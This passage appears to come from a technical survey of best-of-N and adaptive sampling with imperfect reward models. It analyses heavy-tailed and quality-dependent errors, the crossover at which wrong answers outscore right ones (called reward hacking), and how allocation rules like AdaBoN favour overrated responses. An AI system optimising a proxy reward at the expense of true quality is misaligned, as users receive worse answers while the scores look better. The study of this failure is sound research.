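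For example, suppose that 10% of responses are correct, with $Q = 1$, and the rest are wrong, with $Q = 0$. The table gives the share of responses at each score that are correct, for three error distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, on the border between light and heavy. The tail of Student's t with three degrees of freedom shrinks as $1/x^3$.

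| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| 3 | 58% | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 91% | 31% | 21% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 31% | 14% |

With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of a correct answer. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops improving. A correct response needs an error one point smaller than a wrong one to reach the same score, which makes it 4.1 times as likely to reach that score, however high it is. With Student's t errors, the evidence gets weaker above a score of about 2, and the share of correct responses falls back towards the original 10%. Student's t errors also produce scores above 5 about once in 570 responses, compared with once in 290,000 for normal errors.

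Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. They study the average quality of responses that score above a threshold $t$ as $t$ grows without limit. If error and quality are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above), and the tail of quality is lighter by more than a factor of $t$, then this average approaches the average over all responses. Selection therefore raises the score without limit while the gain in quality shrinks to zero. If the error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper bound, average quality above the threshold grows without limit.

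The proof divides the responses that pass the threshold according to their quality:

- Responses of very low quality would need an even larger error than the others, and they are rare to begin with.
- Responses of ordinary quality pass if the error alone is about $t$. The tail of the error is so flat there that quality hardly matters. With a $1/x^3$ tail and a threshold of 100, one extra point of quality raises the chance of passing by only 3%. With standard normal errors and a threshold of just 10, it raises the chance about 15,000-fold.
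- Responses with moderately high quality and a moderately large error need two unusual things at once, which is less likely than one extreme error.
- Responses good enough to pass on quality alone are much rarer than extreme errors, because quality has the lighter tail.

Nearly all of the responses that pass are therefore of the second kind, and their quality is distributed almost as it was before selection.

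Kwa and colleagues state the result for a fixed threshold, but it also applies to best-of-N. Given the second-highest score in a batch, the winner is a random draw from the model's possible responses that score higher. Best-of-N is therefore a threshold rule with the second-highest score as its threshold, and that threshold rises as N grows.

Gui and colleagues prove a matching result when true reward is bounded. As N grows, average true reward approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, a value between its average without selection and its maximum if they are Laplace, and its average without selection if they are heavy-tailed. The fall back to that average can take many samples. In their simulations with Student's t errors, true reward started to fall within 512 samples when the distribution had up to six degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 even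 though in theory it must eventually fall, so a curve that rises throughout an experiment doesn't rule out heavy-tailed errors.

Best-of-N is still less exposed to heavy tails than training is. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some trained models would have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost zero KL divergence from the original model. Best-of-N can't do this because it raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of N. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider rewards whose chance of exceeding $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scale. The best of N then grows no faster than about $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raises this limit by a factor of 1.4 if $\theta = 2$, as for normal scores, and by a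 factor of 4 if $\theta = 1/2$. The limit applies to the score and doesn't guarantee any gain in quality.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The most relevant test used Starling to score 16,000 short passages written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The scores looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side, and a standard estimator found no sign of a heavy tail. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked normal for the OpenAssistant model and were ambiguous for Starling, but best-of-N would never draw such text.

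They also searched directly for text that Starling overrates. The best sequence scored only 2.2, and Llama's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$, so best-of-N sampling would not find it at any realistic N.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. But the evidence covers only two older reward models, and the Llama passages began with random tokens instead of answering one prompt, so they don't show the tail for any particular prompt.

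If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality should not fall as N grows, but it did in several of the experiments described earlier. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

When error is independent of quality, a better response has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one, whatever the shape of the tail, so best-of-N can't do worse on average than picking a response at random. But Huang and colleagues found that choosing the best of 8,192 answers with OASST gave lower accuracy on GSM8K than no selection. Heavy tails alone cannot cause that drop, so OASST's errors must have favoured wrong answers on at least some of those problems.

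### When the size of the error depends on quality

A reward model can favour bad responses without overrating them on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But an excellent response with a quality of 3 always scores 3, while mediocre responses sometimes score 5 or 6. As N grows, the winner is almost always mediocre, and its average quality returns to zero.

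Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern, which they summarise as "scale beats shift", is general for normal errors whose spread varies with quality. In the limit of large N, the winner comes from the quality level with the most spread-out errors, even if that level is the worst one. This is because higher quality adds a fixed amount to the score, while a wider spread helps more at higher scores. Suppose bad responses have a quality of 0 and an error spread of 2, while good ones have a quality of 3 and an error spread of 1. To score 4, a bad response needs an error of two standard deviations and a good one needs only one. To score 10, a bad response needs five and a good one needs seven.

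In simulations where errors were most variable for the worst responses, true reward clearly fell within 512 samples in four of six settings. In the setting with the largest fall, it dropped below the true reward from random selection. In one of the four settings, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

A similar problem arises outside language models. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated matching refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method that used a predictive model to choose assignments and then evaluate them estimated employment gains of around 60%. They show that such false gains can appear even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, because optimisation moves decisions to cases where the model's small biases matter.

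### Correct and incorrect answers compete by their maxima

The argument is simpler for problems with a right answer, because quality has only two levels. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between correct and incorrect responses. If a share $p$ of responses is correct, a batch of N contains about $Np$ correct responses and $N(1-p)$ incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the correct responses exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones.

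Two comparisons between correct and incorrect responses determine how accuracy changes with N. The initial change depends on the chance $a$ that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. With two samples, accuracy is $p^2 + 2p(1-p)a$, which exceeds the single-sample accuracy $p$ exactly when $a$ is above one half. At large N, the change depends on which group has the longer upper tail. The two comparisons can favor different groups, which gives four phases.

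| Usually scores higher in a random pair | Has the longer upper tail | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls towards zero |

Yano and colleagues call the third phase reward hacking. Ordinary ranking benchmarks test the first column, so a reward model can do well on them and still be in this phase.

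Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect responses are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The group with the wider spread wins at large N, regardless of the means. Reward hacking therefore occurs when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. For large N, the highest scores in the two groups are roughly $\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log N}$ and $\mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2 \log N}$. They are equal at

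$$N^\star = e^{k^2/2}, \qquad k = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}.$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, then $k$ is 2.5, the exponent is 3.125 and $N^\star$ is about 23. $N^\star$ rises very quickly as the difference in standard deviations shrinks, reaching about 260 at a difference of 0.3 and about 270,000 at 0.2.

The formula is a leading-order estimate that ignores the share of correct responses and the slow convergence of normal maxima. Yano and colleagues say it gives the N at which incorrect answers catch up, not the N with the highest accuracy. To calculate the difference exactly, suppose half of the responses are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half are incorrect, with scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4.

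| N | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 to 10 | 67% |
| 23 | 65% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Accuracy peaks well before 23 samples but is still close to its peak at 23, and it takes many more samples to do serious harm. The formula gives roughly the number of samples at which problems begin, and Yano and colleagues also use it to decide when to stop sampling.

Even when correct answers eventually win, an imperfect reward model makes the failure rate fall slowly as N grows. With a perfect checker, best-of-N fails only if all N responses are wrong, so the failure rate falls exponentially. With normally distributed reward scores, it falls only as a power of N, apart from factors that change more slowly. If the standard deviation of scores is 20% larger for correct answers than for incorrect ones, the power is $(\sigma_c/\sigma_w)^2 - 1 = 0.44$, so ten times as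 many samples cut the failure rate by a factor of about 2.8, ignoring the slower factors.

### How the scores of correct and incorrect answers differ in practice

Yano and colleagues tested their account on an existing dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They scored the responses with six reward models. The next table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems from MATH. The last column applies the crossover formula to the other columns. Its values are very rough because the figures summarise a whole dataset and small rounding errors change the exponent.

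| Reward model | Mean, correct | Mean, incorrect | Variance, correct | Variance, incorrect | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, 8B | −2.1 | −3.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 | About 4 |
| Allen AI, 8B | −0.07 | −1.0 | 0.87 | 1.8 | About 13 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen, 1.7B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 8.1 | About 70 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen, 8B | 8.3 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 12 | Thousands or more |
| Skywork-V2 Llama, 8B | 18 | 11 | 53 | 74 | Over 10,000 |
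| Skywork-V2 Qwen, 4B | 17 | 11 | 35 | 22 | None |

Correct answers had the higher mean score with every reward model, and incorrect answers had the higher variance with all but one. On individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean in 89% of cases and both the higher mean and the lower variance in 71%. When scores are normally distributed, this combination is the condition for reward hacking.

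Taken literally, that would mean accuracy eventually collapses on most problems, but average accuracy did not collapse within the range tested. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model, it rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192, and it also rose with the other two Skywork Qwen models and the Allen AI model. One reason is that many crossovers lie far beyond 8,192 samples.

Skew is probably another reason the normal formula predicts trouble too early. For four of the six reward models in the table, both groups of scores have a longer tail on the low side. Some of the extra variance among incorrect answers therefore comes from very bad responses whose low scores never win a batch, but the formula treats that variance as if half of it were in the upper tail. Yano and colleagues' tests of fit also suggest skew. When the smallest Skywork model scored MATH answers by another language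 model, Pythia-12B, a normal curve passed the test for 45% of the sets of correct answers and 23% of the incorrect ones, while a skewed normal curve passed for 65% and 43%.

Accuracy collapses on some problems even though the average rises. On the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same 8-billion-parameter model fell from 15.7% at N = 32 to 4.9% at N = 8,192. The size of that fall is somewhat uncertain, because 8,192 is close to the pool size of 10,000 and the result for each problem depends on very few responses. If the problems were selected by how their accuracy changed, that would also exaggerate the decline.

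Gui and colleagues found failures that appear much earlier. They compared 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen 6 percentage points by 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, by between 8 and 17 points. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, so size alone does not prevent such failures. Another was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the one whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

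The distribution of scores did not usefully predict where to limit N. Gui and colleagues tested how well several measures predicted where limiting N would improve accuracy on held-out data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measured accuracy of the top-scoring responses scored 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, but both require answers labelled right or wrong. The spread of scores in the upper tail, which an adaptive rule can observe without labels, scored 0.36.

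## Does adaptive allocation favour overestimated responses?

Adaptive allocation favours overestimated responses if the prompts with the widest spread of scores are also the ones where the reward model makes the largest errors. If wide spreads come from real differences in quality, adaptive allocation finds better responses and the selected ones are less overestimated. Nobody has tested either claim directly, but both follow from the published allocation rules under simple assumptions about scores and errors.

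### Marginal gain depends only on total spread

As before, split each score into true quality and error, $R = Q + E$, with both parts normal and independent. Now let every prompt $i$ have its own quality spread $\tau_i$ and error spread $\varepsilon_i$. The spread of its scores is

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\tau_i^2 + \varepsilon_i^2}.$$

Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The best of $n$ responses then has an expected lead over an average response to the same prompt of

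$$\sigma_i\, m_n \ \text{ in proxy reward, and } \ \frac{\tau_i^2}{\sigma_i}\, m_n \ \text{ in true quality.}$$

A rule that maximises proxy reward gives the next sample to the prompt with the largest $\sigma_i (m_{n_i+1} - m_{n_i})$. To maximise quality, the rule would have to replace $\sigma_i$ with $\tau_i^2/\sigma_i$. But while $\sigma_i$ can be estimated from scores alone, they don't show how much of it comes from error. A longer exploration stage would not help, because it would only make the estimate of $\sigma_i$ more precise.

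Suppose two prompts have score spreads of 1.118 and 2.236 and share 64 samples. The greedy rule gives 23 to the narrow prompt and 41 to the wide one. The wide prompt's 41st sample adds 0.0221 to the expected best score and the narrow prompt's 23rd adds 0.0218, but a 42nd on the wide prompt would add only 0.0216. The next table compares this split with an equal one under two explanations for the same scores. Pairs list the narrow prompt first, and gains are totals over both prompts.

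| | Prompts differ in error | Prompts differ in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality spreads | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Error spreads | 0.5 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Proxy gain, equal split | 6.94 | 6.94 |
| Proxy gain, adaptive split | 7.01 | 7.01 |
| True gain, equal split | 2.78 | 4.17 |
| True gain, adaptive split | 2.70 | 4.31 |
| Overestimate, equal split | 4.17 | 2.78 |
| Overestimate, adaptive split | 4.31 | 2.70 |

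When the prompts differ in error, $\tau_i^2/\sigma_i$ is 0.8944 for the narrow prompt and 0.4472 for the wide one. With $m_{32} = 2.070$, $m_{23} = 1.929$ and $m_{41} = 2.171$, the true gain is

$$(0.8944 + 0.4472) \times 2.070 = 2.78$$

for the equal split and

$$0.8944 \times 1.929 + 0.4472 \times 2.171 = 2.70$$

for the adaptive one. The other column swaps the roles of quality and error, which is why the same numbers reappear in different rows.

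Adaptive allocation raises the proxy reward by 1% under both explanations, but it lowers true quality by about 3% when the prompts differ in error and raises it by almost 4% when they differ in quality. A developer who saw only the proxy reward could not tell whether true quality had fallen or risen.

When the prompts differ in error, the best split for quality is the reverse of the greedy split, with 41 samples for the narrow prompt and 23 for the wide one, for a true gain of 2.80. When they differ in quality, the best split gives 9 samples to the narrow prompt and 55 to the wide one, for a true gain of 4.42. In that case, the greedy rule moves samples in the right direction, but not far enough.

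Unequal noise distorts other kinds of selection too. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models how hiring panels, peer review and similar procedures pass on their judges' errors. Its model reproduces a pattern in which a group with noisier scores gets more than its share of places when everyone must meet the same high cutoff. In adaptive sampling, the noisier prompt also receives more draws, and so has more chances to produce a large error.

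### How fast can error grow with spread?

The share of the score gain that is real is $\lambda = \tau^2/\sigma^2$. Starting from an equal split, moving one sample from the narrow prompt to the wide prompt raises total quality if $\tau^2/\sigma$ is larger for the wide prompt. Since $\tau^2/\sigma = \lambda\sigma$, if the wide prompt's total spread $\sigma$ is $r$ times the narrow prompt's, then $\lambda_{\text{wide}}/\lambda_{\text{narrow}}$ must exceed $1/r$.

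The greedy rule moves many samples, and each one brings less than the one before. Over moderate ranges, $m_n$ rises roughly in a straight line with $\log n$, and the rule divides samples roughly in proportion to spread. Compared with an equal split, the wide prompt's best response then gains in proportion to $\log\frac{2r}{1+r}$, while the narrow prompt's loses in proportion to $\log\frac{1+r}{2}$. Weighting both by $\tau^2/\sigma$ shows that the adaptive split gives better responses overall if, approximately,

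$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{wide}}}{\lambda_{\text{narrow}}} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

If one prompt's spread is twice the other's, adaptive allocation therefore does worse than an equal split only when the real share of the gain falls from 80% to below about 56%. In the example where the prompts differ in error, that share falls to 20%.

Whether adaptive allocation favours overestimated responses depends on how the spread in error changes with the total spread in scores across prompts. If the spread in error is the same on every prompt, the prompts with the widest spread in scores also have the largest share of their spread from true quality, and adaptive allocation helps. If the spreads in quality and error grow in proportion, adaptive allocation raises true quality by the same percentage as the proxy reward. If only the spread in error varies, adaptive allocation makes the responses worse. Even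 a very noisy reward model misdirects no samples if $\lambda$ is equally low on every prompt.

A similar result holds when a checker simply accepts or rejects answers. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studies how to divide repeated attempts among many problems, where a problem leaves the pool once the checker accepts an answer. If the checker wrongly accepts a share $\alpha$ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share $\beta$ of correct ones, an attempt at a problem with success rate $p$ passes with probability

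$$a = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

Bae shows that if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every problem, the best policy still tries problems in decreasing order of $p$, as it would with a perfect checker.

Even equal error rates can remove most of the benefit of choosing well. In one of Bae's simulations, a small language model had 16 attempts per competition mathematics problem. With a perfect checker, a policy guided by another model's past results solved 11.1 percentage points more problems than one that took the problems in turn. The lead fell to 6.7 points when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and to 0.6 points when it accepted 5%. At the 5% rate, wrong acceptances removed most of the unsolvable problems from the pool, whichever policy was used.

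Unequal error rates can reverse the order in which problems are tried. Suppose the language model solves one problem 1% of the time, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers to it. The model solves an easier problem 5% of the time, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers to that one. The checker never rejects a correct answer to either. An attempt then passes 10.9% of the time on the harder problem and 6.0% on the easier one, so ranking problems by pass rate puts the harder one first. Only 9% of the accepted answers to the harder problem are correct, compared with 84% for the easier one.

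### When extra samples do harm

With independent normal errors, a sample allocated to the wrong prompt is mostly wasted, though it still raises quality slightly there. But if that prompt is past its turnover point, the extra sample lowers quality.

Keep the same score spreads and the same 64 samples, but measure quality on a scale from 0 to 1. On the narrow prompt, suppose that each response's quality equals its score percentile, so the best of N has an expected quality of $N/(N+1)$. The wide prompt is the same except that the top 1% of responses are worthless, which gives

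$$\frac{N}{N+1} \times 0.99^{N+1}.$$

Quality on the wide prompt peaks at 0.81 with about ten samples. The next table shows the total for both prompts.

| Samples, narrow prompt | Samples, wide prompt | Total true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 1.67 |
| 23 | 41 | 1.60 |
| 23 | 32 (nine samples unused) | 1.65 |
| 54 | 10 | 1.80 |

The adaptive split is worse than an equal one, and leaving the nine extra samples unused would be better than drawing them for the wide prompt. A marginal-gain rule with a fixed budget would draw them anyway.

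Nor would going further help, because true quality on such a prompt turns only once, as Gui and colleagues also prove.

There is also reason to expect early turnover points on some prompts with wide spreads. Suppose half of the responses are correct, correct responses have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect responses have scores with mean 0. If the standard deviation of the incorrect scores rises from 1.2 to 1.4, the standard deviation of all scores rises only from 1.21 to 1.32. But the number of samples at which incorrect answers catch up, as estimated by the crossover formula of Yano and colleagues, falls from about 270,000 to 23.

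A wider spread can also go with a later crossover, so the source of the spread matters here too. If the incorrect scores keep a standard deviation of 1.4 and the gap between the means grows from 1 to 2, the total spread rises to 1.57 and the crossover returns to about 270,000.

Adaptive allocation can favour a prompt because of the shape of its upper tail, even when spreads are equal. Suppose two prompts' scores both have a standard deviation of 1, but one set is normally distributed and the other follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A greedy rule given both distributions would allocate about 650 of 750 samples to the heavy-tailed prompt. If the heavy tail came from error, and quality had a lighter tail, the highest-scoring response to that prompt would be little better than a random one.

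Published rules would not react so strongly, because AdaBoN's kernel estimate and the normal fit in Scaling-Law Guided search both assume that scores thin out quickly beyond the highest observed. The evidence for heavy-tailed scores in real reward models is also weak, so heavy tails are a smaller concern than errors that vary with quality.

### What real scores suggest

For answers that are either right or wrong, quality is 1 or 0 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct responses. It is zero when the language model always fails or always succeeds. The reward model's scores still vary in both cases, so all of that variation is error in measuring correctness.

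Yano and colleagues' figures for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model on MATH give a rough idea of how much. If every problem had these means (8.3 for correct answers and 4.7 for incorrect ones) and variances (7.1 and 12), the spreads would be as follows.

| Correct responses | Spread of scores | Spread of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.46 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.56 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 3.58 | 0.50 |
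| 90% | 2.96 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 2.66 | 0 |

A problem that the language model cannot solve has almost as wide a spread of scores as one it solves half the time, and a wider spread than one it solves 90% of the time. A rule guided by spread would therefore allocate many samples to problems the model cannot solve. These samples do no direct harm, because every answer is wrong, but they leave fewer samples for other problems. The table overstates the spread within a single problem because the measured variances also include differences between problems.

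A hard batch can contain many such problems. Bae analysed stored samples with 10,000 answers per problem. Llama-3-8B gave no correct answer to 91% of the problems in a competitive programming set, and Pythia-1.4B, a much weaker model, gave none to 64% of the problems in a set from MATH.

Bae also found that reward models can lose their ability to rank answers on hard questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Bae selected those that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly less than 20% of the time. Each of the nine reward models compared scored a correct answer above an incorrect one between 44% and 52% of the time, which is about chance. On similarly hard problems from MATH-500, the figure was 76% for the best reward model and 60% for the next best. These comparisons pool answers to different questions, so differences in the general level of scores between questions may explain part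 of the failure. Even so, sending extra samples to the hard GPQA questions would probably have helped very little.

Another of Bae's analyses, of 492 MATH problems with about 1,830 answers each, is the closest evidence on whether reallocation improves quality where it improves the score. Bae formed many sets of these problems and calculated how much the ideal allocation could improve on an equal one within each set, measured first by reward-model score and then by correctness.

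When responses were scored by either of two reward models, reallocation could raise the score more in sets whose problems differed more in how much they could gain from further sampling. The correlations were 0.50 and 0.76 after controlling for the set's typical difficulty. When responses were judged on correctness, the corresponding correlation was −0.44, and the possible gain was much more closely related to typical difficulty, with a correlation of 0.88. The sets where reallocation could raise the score most were therefore not generally those where it could raise accuracy most.

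Difficulty also mattered for the scores, and for one of the two reward models it correlated more strongly than the differences between problems did. The analysis compares what ideal allocations could achieve under each measure, but it does not allocate samples by score and then check the answers. It therefore supports the concern but does not show that quality falls.

### Errors shared by every response to a prompt

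If the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the error doesn't change how many samples marginal-gain rules such as AdaBoN allocate to that prompt, or which response best-of-N picks.

An error shared by all the candidates does affect rules that compare scores with a fixed standard. Hu and Tang make the same distinction in their model of self-improving systems, where a shared error cancels when the system picks the best candidate but remains when it compares that candidate with the existing version. Arbuzov gives a numerical example with 100 candidates for ten places. Taking the top ten captured 96% of the quality that a perfect judge would have obtained, however far the general level of the candidates drifted. With a threshold set in advance, the figure fell from 85% to 64% as the level drifted, mostly because places went unfilled.

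Under Zuo and Zhu's pass-mark rule, a prompt gets fewer samples when the reward model overrates all of its responses. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the pass mark is two points above their mean, a prompt needs 44 samples on average to pass. That number falls to about six if the reward model overrates every response by one point, and rises to about 740 if it underrates every response by one point. Without a cap, prompts with underrated responses would use up most of the budget, while sampling for those with overrated responses would stop early with mediocre results.

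The method in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* responds in the opposite direction, because it searches for the partial response, or opening, whose completions will reach the highest score. If the reward model favours the confident tone of one opening, it may overrate every completion of that opening, and drawing more completions won't average out the error. All the openings belong to one prompt, so this is a true overestimate, and the method gives the overrated opening more samples.

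For example, suppose that the average quality of completions and the shared error each vary between openings with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best-scoring of seven openings then leads the average opening by 0.96 points, and half of that lead is error. With a total budget of 1,000 samples, the search would spend roughly half on that opening.

### Noise in the estimated gain

Even with a perfect reward model, adaptive rules would still make errors, because they must estimate the gain from further sampling. With 90 normally distributed scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7.5%. If five prompts have identical score distributions, the largest of their five estimates is too high by almost 9% on average. A rule that followed these estimates would divide samples unequally between the prompts, even though an equal split would be best.

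The problem is larger when a rule extrapolates from a few top scores. Suppose a search predicts the best score for each of seven equally good openings, with errors that have a standard deviation of half a point. If it picks the opening with the highest prediction, that prediction will be 0.68 points too high on average, because the optimizer's curse applies to predictions as it does to responses.

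Bae (2026), in *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, shows how much this can distort a reported result. The experiments used neural networks that search for short delivery routes, scored by exact route length rather than by a fallible reward model. Bae estimated how each problem's best route would improve with more samples, chose an allocation from those estimates, and measured the gain on the same samples. For three solvers, the apparent gains over equal allocation were 2.2% to 2.6%.

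Bae first concluded that there was no real gain, but corrected this in November 2026 after calculating the improvement curves exactly. The true gains were 1.1% to 1.6%, so noise had produced 30% to 56% of the apparent gain, depending on the solver. The noise came from estimating the curves by averaging random orderings of the samples, and the greedy allocation had favoured improvements that the noise inflated. AdaBoN also estimates its curves by simulation, with 1,024 simulated batches for each value in the main experiments.

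When half of the routing problems had a layout absent from the solvers' training data, the gains for two solvers were much larger, at 12% to 14%, and held up on separate samples. Route lengths contain no scoring error, so this is an extreme case of prompts differing only in quality.

Noise in the estimates wastes samples but doesn't by itself make the returned response overrated, because the new responses receive new scores. However, a single overrated response in the exploration stage can cause both problems. It can raise the prediction for its opening by more than a point, as in the earlier example with seven top scores. It also remains a candidate, so the search may use half its budget on new samples and still return it.

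### How much damage can concentration do?

Selection pressure grows only with the logarithm of N, which limits how much an allocation rule can vary it between prompts. In the main experiments of Raman and colleagues, five prompts shared a budget averaging 120 samples per prompt, and each prompt received 90 samples for exploration. No prompt could therefore receive more than 240 samples, twice the equal share. Doubling N in this way raises the bound on KL divergence by 0.69 nats.

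With normal errors, the possible loss is small. Suppose four of the five prompts have a quality spread of 1 and an error spread of 0.5, and the fifth has the same quality spread but an error spread of 2. If the rule knew the score distributions exactly, it would give about 192 samples to the fifth prompt and 102 to each of the others. Compared with giving each prompt 120 samples, this would raise the total proxy gain by about 0.6% and lower the total true gain by about 1.3%.

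However, a small rise in KL divergence can come with a large loss of quality. If the top 1% of responses to the fifth prompt are worthless, as in the earlier example, the expected quality of the selected response is 0.29 with 120 samples and 0.14 with 192. The extra samples add less than half a nat but halve the quality. Equal allocation, with 120 samples, already causes most of the decline from the peak of 0.81, which occurs at about ten samples.

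Larger batches also loosen the limit on concentration. Raman and colleagues tested up to 20 prompts with the same budget per prompt, where one prompt could receive 690 samples, or 1.74 nats more than its equal share. Their method beat equal allocation more often as the batch grew, because it had more freedom to move samples. That freedom also lets it reach errors that the exploration stage is unlikely to reveal. An error confined to the top 0.1% of responses appears in 9% of sets of 90 responses and in half of sets of 690.

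Uneven allocation reduces the average selection pressure across prompts. The KL bound is concave in N for N ≥ 2, so starting from an equal split, moving samples from one prompt to another lowers the first prompt's bound by more than it raises the second's. In the 64-sample example, the bound averages 2.50 nats with an equal split and 2.46 with the adaptive one. The concern is therefore how the pressure is distributed across prompts, which the average KL divergence would not reveal.

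Unlike a fixed N, adaptive rules also tend to sample less as the best score rises, because a higher best score lowers the expected gain from another sample. Once an overrated response has appeared, they therefore tend to allocate samples to other prompts, unless that response also makes the estimated spread much wider. This saves samples but doesn't correct the mistake, because the overrated response still has the highest score.

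Stopping rules can lower the selection pressure on every prompt if developers use them to save samples. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a controller that draws at most eight responses per prompt. It drew fewer than eight for many MATH prompts and all eight for most GSM8K prompts. No prompt received more samples than it would have under a fixed N of 8, so none was more exposed to rare scoring errors.

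Without such a cap, a stopping rule can still favour wide spreads. Under the cost-based rule from the third section, prompts with spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2 averaged 21, 38 and 70 samples. If a developer set the cost so that the overall average matched a previous fixed N of 43, the prompt with the widest spread would receive about 60% more samples than before, whether its spread came from quality or from error. A rule based on exact percentiles would treat wide and narrow spreads alike, but it would lose the gains from sampling more when wide spreads reflect real differences in quality.

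## What have experiments on adaptive sampling measured?

Most experiments on adaptive best-of-N measure success with the same reward model that picked the responses. They show that adaptive allocation reaches higher scores with the same number of samples, but not that users get better answers. The main exception is the BEACON paper, which also measured accuracy. BEACON's accuracy was usually about a point below that of best-of-32, but it used 5 to 16 samples per problem instead of 32.

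| Scheme | Language models | Reward models | Samples per prompt | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoN | Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B | RM-Mistral, FsfairX, ArmoRM | 120 on average | Score from the reward model in use |
| Scaling-Law Guided search | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 7B | Two Skywork-V2 models | 100 to 1,000 | Score from the reward model in use |
| BEACON | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Grok-3-Mini | Nemotron 70B, Skywork 8B | At most 32 | Score, correct answers, and an automated judge |

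### Gains in the reward model's own score

Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN on all 12 pairings of the language models and reward models in the table. For each of three sets of chat prompts, they formed 50 batches of five prompts and allotted 600 samples to each batch. They ran AdaBoN and an equal split of the samples 100 times per batch, and counted how often the best scores for the five prompts had a higher total under AdaBoN, with ties counting as half.

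On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the median win rate was between 0.54 and 0.62 depending on the pairing, and at least 76% of batches had a win rate above 0.50. The medians were 0.53 to 0.60 on the second set of prompts and 0.49 to 0.61 on the third. Chance could explain why some batches reached 0.70, because a win rate based on 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.05. Even if the true rate were 0.60 in every batch, the highest of 50 estimates would be about 0.71.

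A median near 0.58 is a modest gain. If scores are normally distributed with similar spreads across prompts, an equal split with 140 samples per prompt would beat one with 120 about 58% of the time, so adaptive allocation helped about as much as drawing one-sixth more samples for every prompt.

Raman and colleagues report a slightly larger benefit, with AdaBoN matching equal splits that have 20% larger budgets. They sum the probability that AdaBoN does at least as well as an equal split with N samples per prompt, for N from 1 to 240. The median totals were 148 to 153, compared with AdaBoN's budget of 120. This comparison overstates the benefit of adaptivity, because an equal split with 120 samples per prompt would also total more than 120. If reward scores are normally distributed, its total would be about 133 when the two methods draw separate samples and 148 when they share samples, because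 ties then count in its favour. The published formula implies shared samples, although the win rates on individual prompts fit separate ones better.

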